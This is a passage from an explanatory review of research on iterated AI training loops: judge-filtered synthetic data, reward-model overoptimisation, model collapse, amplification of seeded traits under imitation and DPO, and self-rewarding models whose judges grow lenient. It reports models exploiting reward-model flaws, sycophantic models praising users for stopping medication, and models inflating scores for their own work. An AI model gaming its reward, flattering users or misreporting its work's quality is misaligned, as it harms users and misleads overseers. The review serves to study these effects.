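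Yi and colleagues' mathematical model is linear regression, which estimates how strongly an outcome depends on several measurements. They make a first estimate of these strengths from a small set of real data and use it to generate new data. The judge rejects points that lie too far from its predictions, and the remaining points give the next estimate. The judge's predictions are based on its own set of values for the strengths, called its "knowledge center", which may differ from the true values.

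Suppose the true value is 2, the judge's center is 2.3 and the first estimate is 1.5. If each round halves the distance to the center, the next four estimates are 1.9, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.25. The error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, then grows towards 0.3. A developer who stopped after one or two rounds would conclude that the judge had helped.

Yi and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the judge's center if the number of accepted points keeps growing from round to round. A stricter judge makes it converge faster, but to the same point. The estimate keeps improving if the center is exactly right, but filtering can make it worse than it was at the start if the center is far from the truth.

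The proof assumes a simple linear relationship with one correct answer, but Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single "true model" to converge to. In one of their more realistic tests, an image model started with 500 real pictures of handwritten digits and retrained for 40 rounds on its own pictures, keeping the 10% that a judge rated most realistic. Its best score on a measure of distance from real images was 21.17 (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a model trained on 60,000 real pictures. When the judge was trained on fewer real pictures, improvement stopped earlier or reversed.

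In the language experiment, a small model was retrained for 15 rounds on its own news summaries, filtered to keep those that overlapped most with reference summaries written by people. Its scores rose and then levelled off, while the scores of a model retrained on unfiltered summaries fluctuated without improving. Because the filter relied on reference summaries, the experiment does not show how a biased judge would affect a language model.

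This loop ends at a different point from Ferbach and colleagues' loop because this judge has a fixed ideal. If it accepts answers of around 200 words, shorter answers get longer and longer ones get shorter until they approach that length. This judge resembles a female with an absolute preference in Lande's model.

### Several judges with different preferences

A loop with one reward eventually leaves only the judge's favourite answers. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, showed that using more than one reward can keep more variety. They used the same loop as Ferbach and colleagues, but picked one of two rewards at random for each selection. Under certain conditions, the model eventually divides its answers between the two rewards' favourites, roughly in proportion to how often each reward is used.

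The proof requires the two groups of favourites to be separate and the starting model to produce some answers from each. Each reward must also score its own favourites well above the other's, and the share of all other answers must fall on average in every round. If the two rewards are used equally often and each scores its own favourites at least 2.3 points above the other's, each group ends up with between 44 and 56 percent of the answers. As the gap grows, both shares approach 50 percent.

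The CIFAR-10 results were less even. The researchers measured variety with entropy, which is 0 when all pictures belong to one class and about 2.3 when all ten classes are equally common.

| Rewards in use | Entropy of the final pictures |
|---|---|
| One | 0.03 |
| Two, in use 30% and 70% of the time | 0.04 |
| Two, in use 40% and 60% of the time | 0.79 |
| Two, in use equally often | 1.10 |
| Five, in use equally often | 1.69 |

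A 30–70 split between two classes would give an entropy of about 0.61, but the model collapsed almost as completely as it did with one reward. So a less common preference may need more weight in practice than the ideal model implies.

Falahati and colleagues also ran 30 rounds with Qwen2.5 1.5B, using one reward for helpfulness and another for safety. With only one reward, the model improved on that quality and got worse on the other. With both, it stayed competitive on each. Its answers were also more varied, with about 60 percent of their two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47 to 49 percent under a single reward.

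Using judges with different rewards doesn't protect against a quirk that the judges share. If both judges give the habit 0.3 extra reward, its odds grow as they would under one judge, and the habit reaches 95.5 percent after 20 rounds.

Two judges with opposite preferences can still make a rare habit more common. Suppose one judge adds 0.3 to the reward for the habit, the other subtracts 0.3, and each makes half of the selections. Under the large-K formula, the habit slowly rises from 5 percent towards 50 percent, because while it is rare, the judge that rewards it raises its share by more than the other judge lowers it. If the developer instead averages the two judges' rewards before each selection, the adjustments cancel out and the habit stays at 5 percent.

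### Retraining the judge between rounds

A refreshed judge can lose a quirk that a fixed judge would keep rewarding. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual form of iterated training, in which the latest model writes new pairs of answers and people choose between them. The developer adds these choices to the earlier ones, trains a new reward model on all of them and uses it to train the model again. If the model has learned to exploit a flaw in the old reward model, the new comparisons will include answers that show the flaw.

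But correcting the judge does not necessarily correct the model. Suppose the judge gives the habit 0.3 extra reward in the first round, and each refresh halves that preference. The extra rewards add up to 0.6 over many rounds. If each round continues from the latest model, the habit's rate rises from 5 to about 8.8 percent and stays there, because the corrected judge stops rewarding the habit but does not penalize it. If each round restarts from the original model, the rate depends only on the latest judge and falls back towards 5 percent.

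In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested these choices in AlpacaFarm, a simulated setting for training on human feedback. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters, using reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters in supplying the preference labels, and also measured the quality of the results.

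Each experiment had four rounds. In each round, the researchers collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They checked the trained model on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps, and repeated almost every experiment eight times with different random seeds.

Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round. In the first round, the large reward model's scores fell below zero once the trained model had moved far enough from its starting point. When each round restarted from the original model, scores at such distances stayed positive by the fourth round. The small and large reward models' scores also came closer together, although most methods improved little after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method, and the reward models still disagreed most about answers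 far from those in the training data.

Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, ahead of using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round. By the fourth round, the full collection was four times as large as the latest set, so its size may explain much of the advantage. Averaging small reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one, but some ways of combining larger models came close to the best method.

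### Where each round starts

In the same study, restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the latest model, the model overoptimised again in the second round. Its average score from the large reward model then stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward models had new data. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the model's answers, which leaves later training with less to select from. Starting from a point between the earlier and latest models gave steady improvement on average, but did not fix the most badly overoptimised runs.

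Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found similar results with DPO in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a model a trait such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained it to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's. The trait often grew, in some runs to an extreme, when each round continued from the latest model, but mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original model. However, restarting also discards useful changes that the judge did not need to correct.

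Refreshing can also take several rounds to have an effect. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested whether iterated training could limit a bias that grew during preference training. After each round, the researchers collected four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and trained a new reward model on the old and new data together. They then restarted training from the original model. The bias still rose rapidly in the first three rounds and more slowly in the fourth. The new data largely suppressed it only in the fifth.

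The fifth round also lost some of the improvement in the model's win rate. Refreshing a judge with another model's verdicts makes it independent of the loop only if that other model is also independent of the loop. Here the new rankings came from GPT-4.1, so they could correct only biases that GPT-4.1 did not share.

### What simulated preferences leave out

In Wolf and colleagues' study, the large reward model defined quality, so any quirk it had would have counted as an improvement. The results show that a reward model can come closer to the source of its labels over several rounds, but they don't show that the source is right. The researchers also measured overall scores, not particular habits, so a formatting habit, for example, could have spread even while overoptimisation fell.

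A single model also judges more uniformly than a group of people, who disagree with one another. A developer may replace human raters between rounds or change their instructions, which could shift the preferences in the new data for reasons unrelated to the trained model. Four rounds of simulated labels cannot show how a loop would respond to such shifts.

The large reward model also stayed the same in all four rounds, whereas people's preferences may change as they use AI. Roe and colleagues cite evidence that users' preferences can drift towards what models already do. If people came to like a model's habit because they saw it often, their new choices would train the refreshed judge to favour it more strongly. Human feedback would then be part of the loop instead of an outside check on it. Such a shift in preferences would resemble a positive Ψ in Bailey and Moore's model, where females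 exposed to larger ornaments come to prefer them.

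## Repeated training on a predecessor's outputs without a judge

Models often learn from their predecessors' answers without a judge, for example when a developer reuses a model's answers as training examples or collects web text that earlier models wrote. If a habit grows under these conditions, inheritance alone can amplify it, so when a loop does include a judge, researchers should not attribute all of the habit's growth to the judge.

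### How rare outputs disappear

Suppose a model ends 1 percent of its answers with an offer of further help, and the next model learns from 100 of those answers. On average, one of the 100 contains the offer, but there is a 37 percent chance that none does. A model that imitates such a set perfectly will never make the offer, and neither will later models in the chain. If three of the 100 answers contain the offer, the rate triples to 3 percent.

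Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied model collapse, the long-run result of this process. A model first loses rare outputs (early collapse), and later its outputs have little variety and barely resemble the original data (late collapse). Besides the limited number of samples, the researchers named two other causes of collapse, a model too simple to represent the data and a training procedure that fits the data imperfectly. These errors can also make a model produce things that the original data never contained.

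When sampling is the only source of error, every chain of models eventually repeats a single output forever, and each output's chance of being the one repeated equals its original frequency. A habit that starts at 5 percent therefore has a 5 percent chance of taking over and a 95 percent chance of dying out. Across many chains, its average rate stays at 5 percent, so sampling error does not systematically make habits more common. Genetic drift changes ornaments in small populations through the same process.

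Drift is also slow when each model learns from many answers. By a standard approximation from population genetics, a habit that appears in 5 percent of answers takes about 40 generations on average to either vanish or spread to every answer, if each generation has 100 answers. With 50,000 answers per generation, it takes about 20,000 generations.

A trait that varies continuously, such as answer length, can drift too. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the curve drifts away from the original data and its spread shrinks to zero. In a chain like this, all answers would end up the same length, which could be far from the original average.

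The researchers also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. Perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher than that for models trained on their predecessors' text, but the increase was minor when each generation also saw a random 10 percent of the original data.

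### Keeping the original data

Most early experiments on collapse discarded the old data in every generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that data usually accumulates, because older text stays on the web when new text appears. They trained chains of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The models became worse at predicting the original stories when each generation's stories replaced the earlier ones, but did as well as before or better when the new stories were added to the earlier ones.

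When the researchers replaced the old stories with enough new ones to match the size of the accumulated set, the models still got worse, though more slowly, so the benefit of keeping the old stories did not come only from having more data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues used linear regression to explain the difference. If new data replaces old data, each generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations produce ten times as much as one. If data accumulates, the newest batch is a shrinking part of the total, and generation *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much error as the first. The total error (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) therefore never exceeds 1.65 times the first generation's, however many generations follow.

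Accumulation limits how far a habit's rate drifts for the same reason. If a habit appears in 5 of the first 100 answers and each generation adds 100 more, its rate in the whole collection will typically end up between about 3 and 7 percent. If each generation's answers replaced the previous ones, the rate would eventually reach 0 or 100 percent.

Rare details can still disappear while the overall error stays low. In a test with pictures of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the decline, but later models still seemed to stop producing faces with glasses and accessories. The original data can also come from models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, so keeping those stories in the training data preserves whatever habits the two models had.

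### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Later work has narrowed the debate that these 2024 papers began, but has not settled it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that a chain of models trained on accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the original data's share of the total approaches zero, provided that standard statistical assumptions hold and each generation's sample is large enough. The required sample size grows only slowly with the number of generations. The paper also constructed artificial cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

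Other results seem to contradict this. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Both findings can be true, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors keep growing from generation to generation, whereas the proof concerns whether additional data still helps. *Position* (2025), a paper about the terminology, notes that researchers looking at the same results can disagree about whether collapse occurred.

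*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studied networks of models that learn from one another. Whether a model collapses depends on whether any of its data traces back to an unstable source, meaning a model with no stable data of its own to learn from. A model can learn entirely from synthetic text without collapsing if the model that wrote the text had stable sources.

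*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026) describes collapse as inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data and avoidable with a high enough share of real data. The required share is still an open question. *Preventing Model Collapse* (September 2026) notes that small fixed shares of real data seem insufficient and tries to calculate how much human data is necessary.

This research mostly concerns whether a model keeps the variety and accuracy of its original data. It gives little reason to expect a rare quirk to grow, since rare outputs disappear first. A common quirk could grow, especially if the way a model generates text favours outputs that are already common.

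### Generation settings that favour likely text

A developer can make a model's outputs less random by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses words according to its probabilities. Below 1, it chooses likely words more often than those probabilities imply, and at 0 it always chooses the most likely word.

Sampling at a low temperature can amplify a majority habit without any judge. If temperature affected whole habits as it affects single words, a temperature of 0.8 would multiply a habit's log-odds by 1.25 in each generation. A habit found in 60 percent of answers would reach 62 percent after one generation, 78 percent after five and 98 percent after ten, while a habit at 40 percent would fall to 2 percent after ten. A fixed judge choosing among many answers adds the same amount to the log-odds in every round, but with low temperature the log-odds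 increase by more as the habit becomes more common. Real habits depend on many word choices, so they would not follow these figures exactly.

Low temperature also speeds up collapse. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments with replaced data, the models got worse faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.

This effect complicates the best-known study of bias in such a chain. In *Bias Amplification* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 US news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a synthetic version of each article, always choosing the most likely continuation. They trained the next model on these versions and continued the process for ten generations. They used a classifier trained on other articles to label the political slant of the results.

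Before the experiment, few of GPT-2's articles leaned left. The classifier labelled 47 percent right-leaning and 48 percent centrist. The right-leaning share rose to 54 percent after training on the balanced set and peaked at 68 percent in the sixth generation. When each generation was also trained on 10 percent of the real articles, or on all the earlier data, the share was about 42 percent after ten generations.

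Real data with the same slant as the model can prevent collapse without stopping bias from growing. In another chain, the researchers began with only centrist articles and again kept 10 percent of them in every generation. This prevented the text from deteriorating, but the share of centrist articles still rose from 73 to 88 percent.

Wang and colleagues found further support for this distinction inside the models. Changes in 3,243 of GPT-2's neurons tracked the change in political slant, and changes in 1,033 tracked text quality, with 389 neurons in both groups. If the two groups were unrelated, about 364 neurons would be in both by chance. The groups therefore look unrelated, although these correlations cannot show what caused either change.

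The figures for political slant are less certain than they seem because the researchers ran each condition only once, and the text in the chain without real data soon became repetitive. By the tenth generation, one article was largely the words "the president" repeated, and the classifier gave it a 58 percent chance of being right-leaning. A classifier trained on professional journalism may not label such text meaningfully.

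The researchers' simulation suggests that imitation alone did not cause the growth. They repeatedly fitted a curve to 100,000 samples from the previous curve, and the result barely changed over ten generations. The curve narrowed and moved towards an initial bias only when each fit gave extra weight to samples that were likely under the previous curve. Always choosing the most likely continuation similarly favours GPT-2's existing leanings.

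### A chain of learners with a shared bias

Cognitive scientists studied chains of this kind long before language models existed, to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the last. In their theory of iterated learning, a learner sees examples from a teacher, infers the rule the teacher follows, and produces examples for the next learner. To infer the rule, the learner combines the examples with a prior, the probabilities it gives to possible rules before seeing any evidence.

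For example, suppose every learner believes that teachers come in two types, a frequent type that offers further help in 80 percent of answers and an infrequent type that does so in 20 percent. Each learner starts by giving the frequent type a probability of 30 percent. It sees a single answer, updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and adopts one of the types at random according to the updated probabilities. The table shows the chance that a learner adopts the frequent type.

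| Generation | First teacher offers often | First teacher offers rarely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 52% | 20% |
| 2 | 37% | 27% |
| 3 | 32% | 29% |
| 4 | 31% | 30% |

Both chains approach 30 percent, the probability that the learners shared from the start, and the first teacher's habit no longer matters. This happens more slowly when each learner sees more answers. With ten answers instead of one, a chain that starts with a frequent teacher still has a 70 percent chance of having a frequent learner after ten generations.

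*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) recounts that Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved the general result in 2007. An experiment with people found the same pattern. In chains of participants, each person learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's responses. Within four generations, the chains settled on a rising straight line, whatever relationship the first participant had seen.

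*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to language models. Its learners always adopt the most probable rule instead of choosing at random, which can exaggerate the shared bias. Suppose the prior for frequent offers in the example were 15 percent. Even after seeing an offer, a learner would assign the frequent type a probability of only 41 percent, so it would adopt the other type. The habit would disappear in one generation, whereas it would stay at around 15 percent among learners that chose at random.

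Ren and colleagues proved that such a chain converges to a peak of the shared prior, considering only the rules the training process allows. Their proof relies on an analogy with a standard statistical algorithm, and small cases can behave differently. With the original prior of 30 percent and one answer per learner, each learner would copy what it saw, and the chain would keep switching between the two types.

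In one test, a language model invented acronyms after seeing 20 examples, and its acronyms then served as examples for the next generation. The model's weights never changed. The researchers expected it to favour acronyms that spell common English words, because models tend to prefer frequent words.

| Common words among the first 20 examples | Common words in the final generation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44% |
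| 20% | 94% |
| 30% | 93% |
| 40% | 98% |
| 50% | 96% |

Most of the chains ended in nearly the same place despite their different starting points, as the theory predicts for learners with the same bias. Results for the chain that began at 10 percent varied widely between runs. When only uncommon acronyms could pass to the next generation, common words made up 22 to 50 percent of the final examples, so selection could limit the effect of the model's bias.

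Ren and colleagues also studied how answer length grows under DPO. In each round, Llama 2 7B wrote several answers to each prompt, another language model ranked them for helpfulness, and the researchers trained Llama to prefer the top answer to the bottom one. Its answers grew much longer than those of a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. When the researchers told the ranking model to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and the answers remained helpful, but asking more strongly for brevity made them less helpful.

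They attribute this growth to a bias in the trained model that repeated training amplifies. However, a judge ranked every answer, and changing the judge's instructions changed the result. A fixed judge that mildly favours long answers could have produced the same growth, so this experiment cannot show how much came from inheritance alone.

### What happens to language over ten generations

Guo and colleagues (2026) removed the judge and changed the models' weights. They trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for ten generations, using 50,000 passages that the previous generation had written. Each generation started from the same original model, so only the text passed from one generation to the next. They repeated each chain five times.

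Rare sentence patterns lost the most variety. The least common quarter kept 32 percent of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent. Patterns that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence structures.

Meanwhile, grammar became more regular. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43 percent, starting with the rare ones. By the third generation the models were writing "wringed" instead of "wrung", but "went" mostly survived to the end. The same happened in German and Turkish, which also became more regular. Nobody rewarded regular verbs, so the training amplified the models' existing tendency without a judge.

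Sampling error is unlikely to explain changes this fast, except in extremely rare patterns, because it causes only very slow drift with 50,000 passages. The generation settings probably contributed. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely words at each step, and both settings favour common forms. Lower temperatures made the changes happen sooner.

One result distinguishes iterated learning from simple deterioration. The researchers measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This consistency rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in the first three generations of the Llama chain, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When the chain began with artificially regular text, the score started at 0.52, rose slightly to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. The two chains ended with similar scores despite starting from very different text.

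Discarding a random 30 percent of the passages in each generation did not affect this decline. Discarding the 30 percent that another model scored lowest on tests of comprehension and consistency kept the score at 0.48, so selecting passages by content preserved a structure that was otherwise lost.

### Seven seeded traits

A habit that comes from a judge's quirk may differ from a leaning shared by every model in the chain. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe and colleagues studied the first kind by giving models unusual traits and checking whether those traits grew stronger. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

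The seven traits were a mystical and effusive tone, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for human nature, pessimism about shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA, and misalignment, which was trained with examples of reckless financial advice. The first model, called the seed model, was trained on examples of one trait. In each later cycle, a model was trained on its predecessor's outputs.

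GPT-4o mini scored the models' answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in any cycle from the fourth onward, the model scored at least 15 points higher than the seed model. This rule is lenient in that a single high score is enough. But a run whose seed model scores above 85 cannot meet it, so the rule can miss growth in a trait that starts out strong.

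Roe and colleagues tried chat fine-tuning, document training, and DPO. In chat fine-tuning, each model was trained to imitate its predecessor's answers to requests for advice. In document training, it was trained to imitate free-form text that began with a neutral phrase such as "Teenager wins national science competition". In the main experiments with each of these two methods, every cycle restarted from the initial model, which had never been trained on the seed examples.

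When each model was trained to imitate its predecessor, the traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough data, the mystical tone lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. Results were erratic when there was little data. Superstitious optimism grew in two runs that used 24 seed examples, but with 26, it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle.

Document training amplified a trait in 12 of 270 trials (4.4 percent). In Qwen3 32B, the mystical tone and misalignment grew when each model was trained on 30 documents, but not when it was trained on 50. Some of these cases reappeared when the researchers changed the training settings slightly, but most such changes made the trait fade.

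For chat fine-tuning, the researchers took settings that had produced amplification and reran them with new random seeds, which change the sampled answers and the course of training. In some reruns they kept the original seed model, and in others they trained a new one.

| Trait | Amplified with the original seed model | Amplified with a new seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 36 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
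| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Mystical tone | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about NVIDIA | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

For traits other than hopelessness, only 7 of 110 repeats with the original seed model showed growth. The researchers had picked these settings because the trait grew the first time, so many of the original cases were probably due to chance.

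The repeats with new seed models make amplification look more fragile than it is. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples could raise a model's score from about 5 to about 40. A new seed model trained near that boundary often did not acquire the trait, so later cycles had nothing to amplify.

When a trait grew under imitation, it usually damaged the models. The most optimistic ones answered almost entirely in lucky emojis, and the most hopeless repeated apologies. Developers would notice such failures quickly. Sycophancy was an exception, because some models stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

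These results are compatible with the spread of regular verbs in Guo and colleagues' study. The original model in that study leaned toward regular grammar, but Roe and colleagues implanted traits that their initial model mostly lacked. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, scored only about 4.5 for hopelessness before training. Each cycle restarted from the initial model, so iterated learning predicts that the model's own leanings would gradually replace the implanted trait, more slowly when each cycle had more data.

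### Why traits grew under continual DPO

Under DPO, traits often grew when each cycle continued from the latest model. In Qwen3 4B, the mystical tone and superstitious optimism grew strongly across a wide range of settings, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. The models generally stayed coherent, although their sentences became shorter.

The researchers found no significant amplification when they continued from the latest model with document training, so this alone was not enough to cause it. DPO also contrasts the predecessor's answers with the initial model's, which explains the difference.

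Imitation stops changing a model's behavior once the model matches its predecessor. If 10 percent of the predecessor's answers offer further help, the model learns to make the offer 10 percent of the time. DPO instead rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and it can keep pushing the model in that direction after it has matched its predecessor.

Suppose the initial model makes the offer in 5 percent of its answers and the seed model in 10 percent. Among pairs where only one answer makes the offer, that answer is the preferred one 68 percent of the time, which DPO treats as a mild preference for offers. This share rises to 84 percent once the latest model makes the offer in 22 percent of its answers, and to 98 percent once it does so in 70 percent.

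The apparent preference equals the gap in log-odds between the latest model and the initial one. The values in the table hold if each DPO cycle moves the model by half of that gap and imitation copies the habit perfectly.

| Cycle | Imitation | DPO from the latest model | DPO from the initial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (seed model) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 22% | 6.0% |
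| 3 | 10% | 40% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 10% | 70% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 10% | 94% | 5.1% |

When training continues from the latest model, each cycle adds to the existing gap, and the larger gap then produces a stronger push, whereas a restart must rebuild the gap from nothing and recovers only half of it. Roe and colleagues found the same general pattern. With restarts, they saw amplification only when they combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

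Restarting might protect less well if each cycle trained for longer. In theory, fully optimised DPO moves the model by the gap divided by the penalty strength β, or ten times the gap when β is 0.1. A habit could then grow even if every cycle restarted from the initial model. Roe and colleagues trained on each pair only once and used at most a few hundred pairs per cycle, so their models were probably far from fully optimised.

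The growing preference in these experiments comes from the researchers' rule of always treating the predecessor's answer as the preferred one. They meant the rule to represent users who consistently prefer the newest model, and they acknowledge that users might stop preferring it if a trait became extreme. A real judge might also ignore the trait or dislike it from the start. Roe and colleagues never asked the trained models to compare answers, so their results give no estimate of the coupling, which is how much a judge's liking for a trait rises as the trait becomes stronger in the model the judge descends from.

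## When the judge descends from the model it trains

Roe and colleagues' models learned from their predecessors but never judged anything. In self-rewarding training, a model writes answers, scores them and trains on its own scores, and the resulting model does the same in the next round. A habit and a preference for that habit can then pass down together, as genes for an ornament and for a preference for it do in Fisher's argument, so the preference can grow along with the habit.

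### One model as writer and judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced the method at Meta in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of judging. In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each one out of 5 three times. The researchers averaged each answer's scores, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and trained the latest model on these pairs with DPO.

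| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length in characters | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The last column shows the share of answer pairs that the model ranked in the same order as people did. This share rose even though the researchers added no new examples of judging. They suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions in general also gets better at following instructions to judge.

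Answers became 42 percent longer in the first round and 64 percent longer in the second. This acceleration could reflect a runaway feedback loop or the larger training set in the second round, which had 6,942 pairs compared with 3,964 in the first. A judge from outside the loop can lengthen answers just as much. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), an external reward model supplied the preferences, and by the third round the answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's when the researchers did not penalise length.

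Yuan and colleagues would have had to show all three models the same pairs of equally good long and short answers to find out whether the judge's preference for length had grown. Agreement with human rankings can't show this, because a judge can become more accurate overall while one of its quirks gets stronger. GPT-4 determined the win rates, and the researchers acknowledge that length may have influenced them. However, in blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the researchers also favoured the later models more strongly over a baseline.

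The scoring instructions also favored a particular style. They gave the fourth of five points to answers "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", which encouraged the judge to reward sounding like an assistant in every round. Because the instructions were fixed, the written preference could not grow through inheritance, but the model's interpretation of it could change.

### Training the judge on its own judgments

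*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) gave the model a third role, that of "meta-judge". After scoring an answer several times, the model compared two of its own written judgments and chose the more accurate one. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the preferred judgments as well as the preferred answers.

They also changed how they chose the training pairs, because the judge favoured long answers. They took the shortest of the answers scoring near the top as the preferred one and the longest of those scoring near the bottom as the rejected one. Over four rounds, average length stayed between 1,949 and 2,064 characters, while the win rate adjusted for length rose from 27.9 to 39.4 percent. With the same length control but no training in judging, the adjusted win rate rose from 26.9 to 35.5 percent. When they switched off the length control for the fourth round, average length reached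 2,212 characters, so the tendency towards longer answers had not gone away.

Two of the meta-judge's own quirks grew sharply after a single round of training:

| Meta-judge's choice | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment with the higher score | 63% | 98% |
| The judgment shown first, when both gave the same score | 48% | 88% |

The first row comes close to a self-reinforcing preference. A meta-judge that favours high scores trains the judge to give them, and the same model becomes the next meta-judge. Measured in log-odds, the meta-judge's preference for the higher score grew about sevenfold. The bias towards the first judgment grew even though the researchers had shown every pair in both orders and weighted the results to counteract it.

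The judge changed as well. The researchers had successive versions of it score answers from the original Llama 3 model, and the average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds of judge training. Since the model writing the answers had not changed, the judge must have become more lenient. Scores crowded near the maximum make good answers harder to tell apart, although leniency does not favour any particular kind of answer.

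The researchers stopped training the judge after two rounds, partly because of these biases. Two measurements cannot show whether the biases would have kept growing, or how much of their growth came from training that made the model's choices more decisive. The judge's agreement with GPT-4 also rose on one set of answer pairs, from 51 percent before the first round to 57 percent after the fourth, so a developer who tracked only agreement would have seen the judge improve and missed the growing biases.

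### Inflated scores without any training

A model's scores for its own work can also become less accurate while its weights stay the same. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies self-refinement, in which a model writes something, criticises it and rewrites it. The model keeps a rewrite only if it gives the new version a better score.

In the main test, models translated sentences from less widely used languages into English and scored the results from −25 to 0, where 0 means no errors. The researchers defined self-bias as the model's score minus the true score. A graduate student supplied human scores for a sample of translations from Yoruba.

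| Model | Self-bias at the start | Self-bias after ten rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The human scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations. In one case, the correct translation described mice that were no longer diabetic, but GPT-4's second rewrite described non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes. GPT-4 gave this rewrite a perfect score of 0, while the human score was −11, the same as for the first attempt.

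Selection alone can make self-bias grow, without a runaway feedback loop. If a model's scores are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, it will keep a disproportionate number of rewrites that it has overrated. Repeating the process adds more of them, even though the model's standards never change.

The same thing happens when a self-rewarding model picks the best of several answers. Llama 2 7B overrated its translations by 8.8 points when it wrote one per sentence, and by 20.9 points when it wrote 32 and picked the one it rated highest. Xu and colleagues did not train a model on these picks, but doing so could teach the next model whatever misled the judge, so a selection effect might become a lasting bias.

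Self-bias levelled off after the fifth rewrite in Llama 2 70B but kept growing in the 7B and 13B versions. When a separate model that could see the correct translation pointed out the errors, the rewrites improved and the self-bias was much smaller.

### Do successive judges agree?

A quirk can grow by inheritance only if each judge passes it to the next. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) measured how much successive judges agreed in general. They used the implied score from DPO, with the original model as the reference, instead of asking the model for written verdicts, which they considered unreliable in models with around 7 billion parameters.

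For each prompt, the latest model and its predecessor ranked the same five answers. In ordinary self-rewarding with Llama 3, they put only 39 percent of pairs in the same order after one round and 46 percent after two, compared with 50 percent by chance. Judges this inconsistent would not reliably pass on their overall preferences, although they could still pass on one strong preference, such as for length, even if their rankings were mostly random.

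In training, CREAM puts less weight on the preferred order when the two rankings disagree. If they agree on 70 percent of pairs, for example, the preferred order gets a weight of 0.7 and the reverse order gets 0.3. Agreement between successive judges rose to 73 percent after one round and 92 percent after two. The scores below are average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and school maths.

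| Model and method | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, ordinary self-rewarding | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.1 |
| Llama 2, CREAM | 49.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 |
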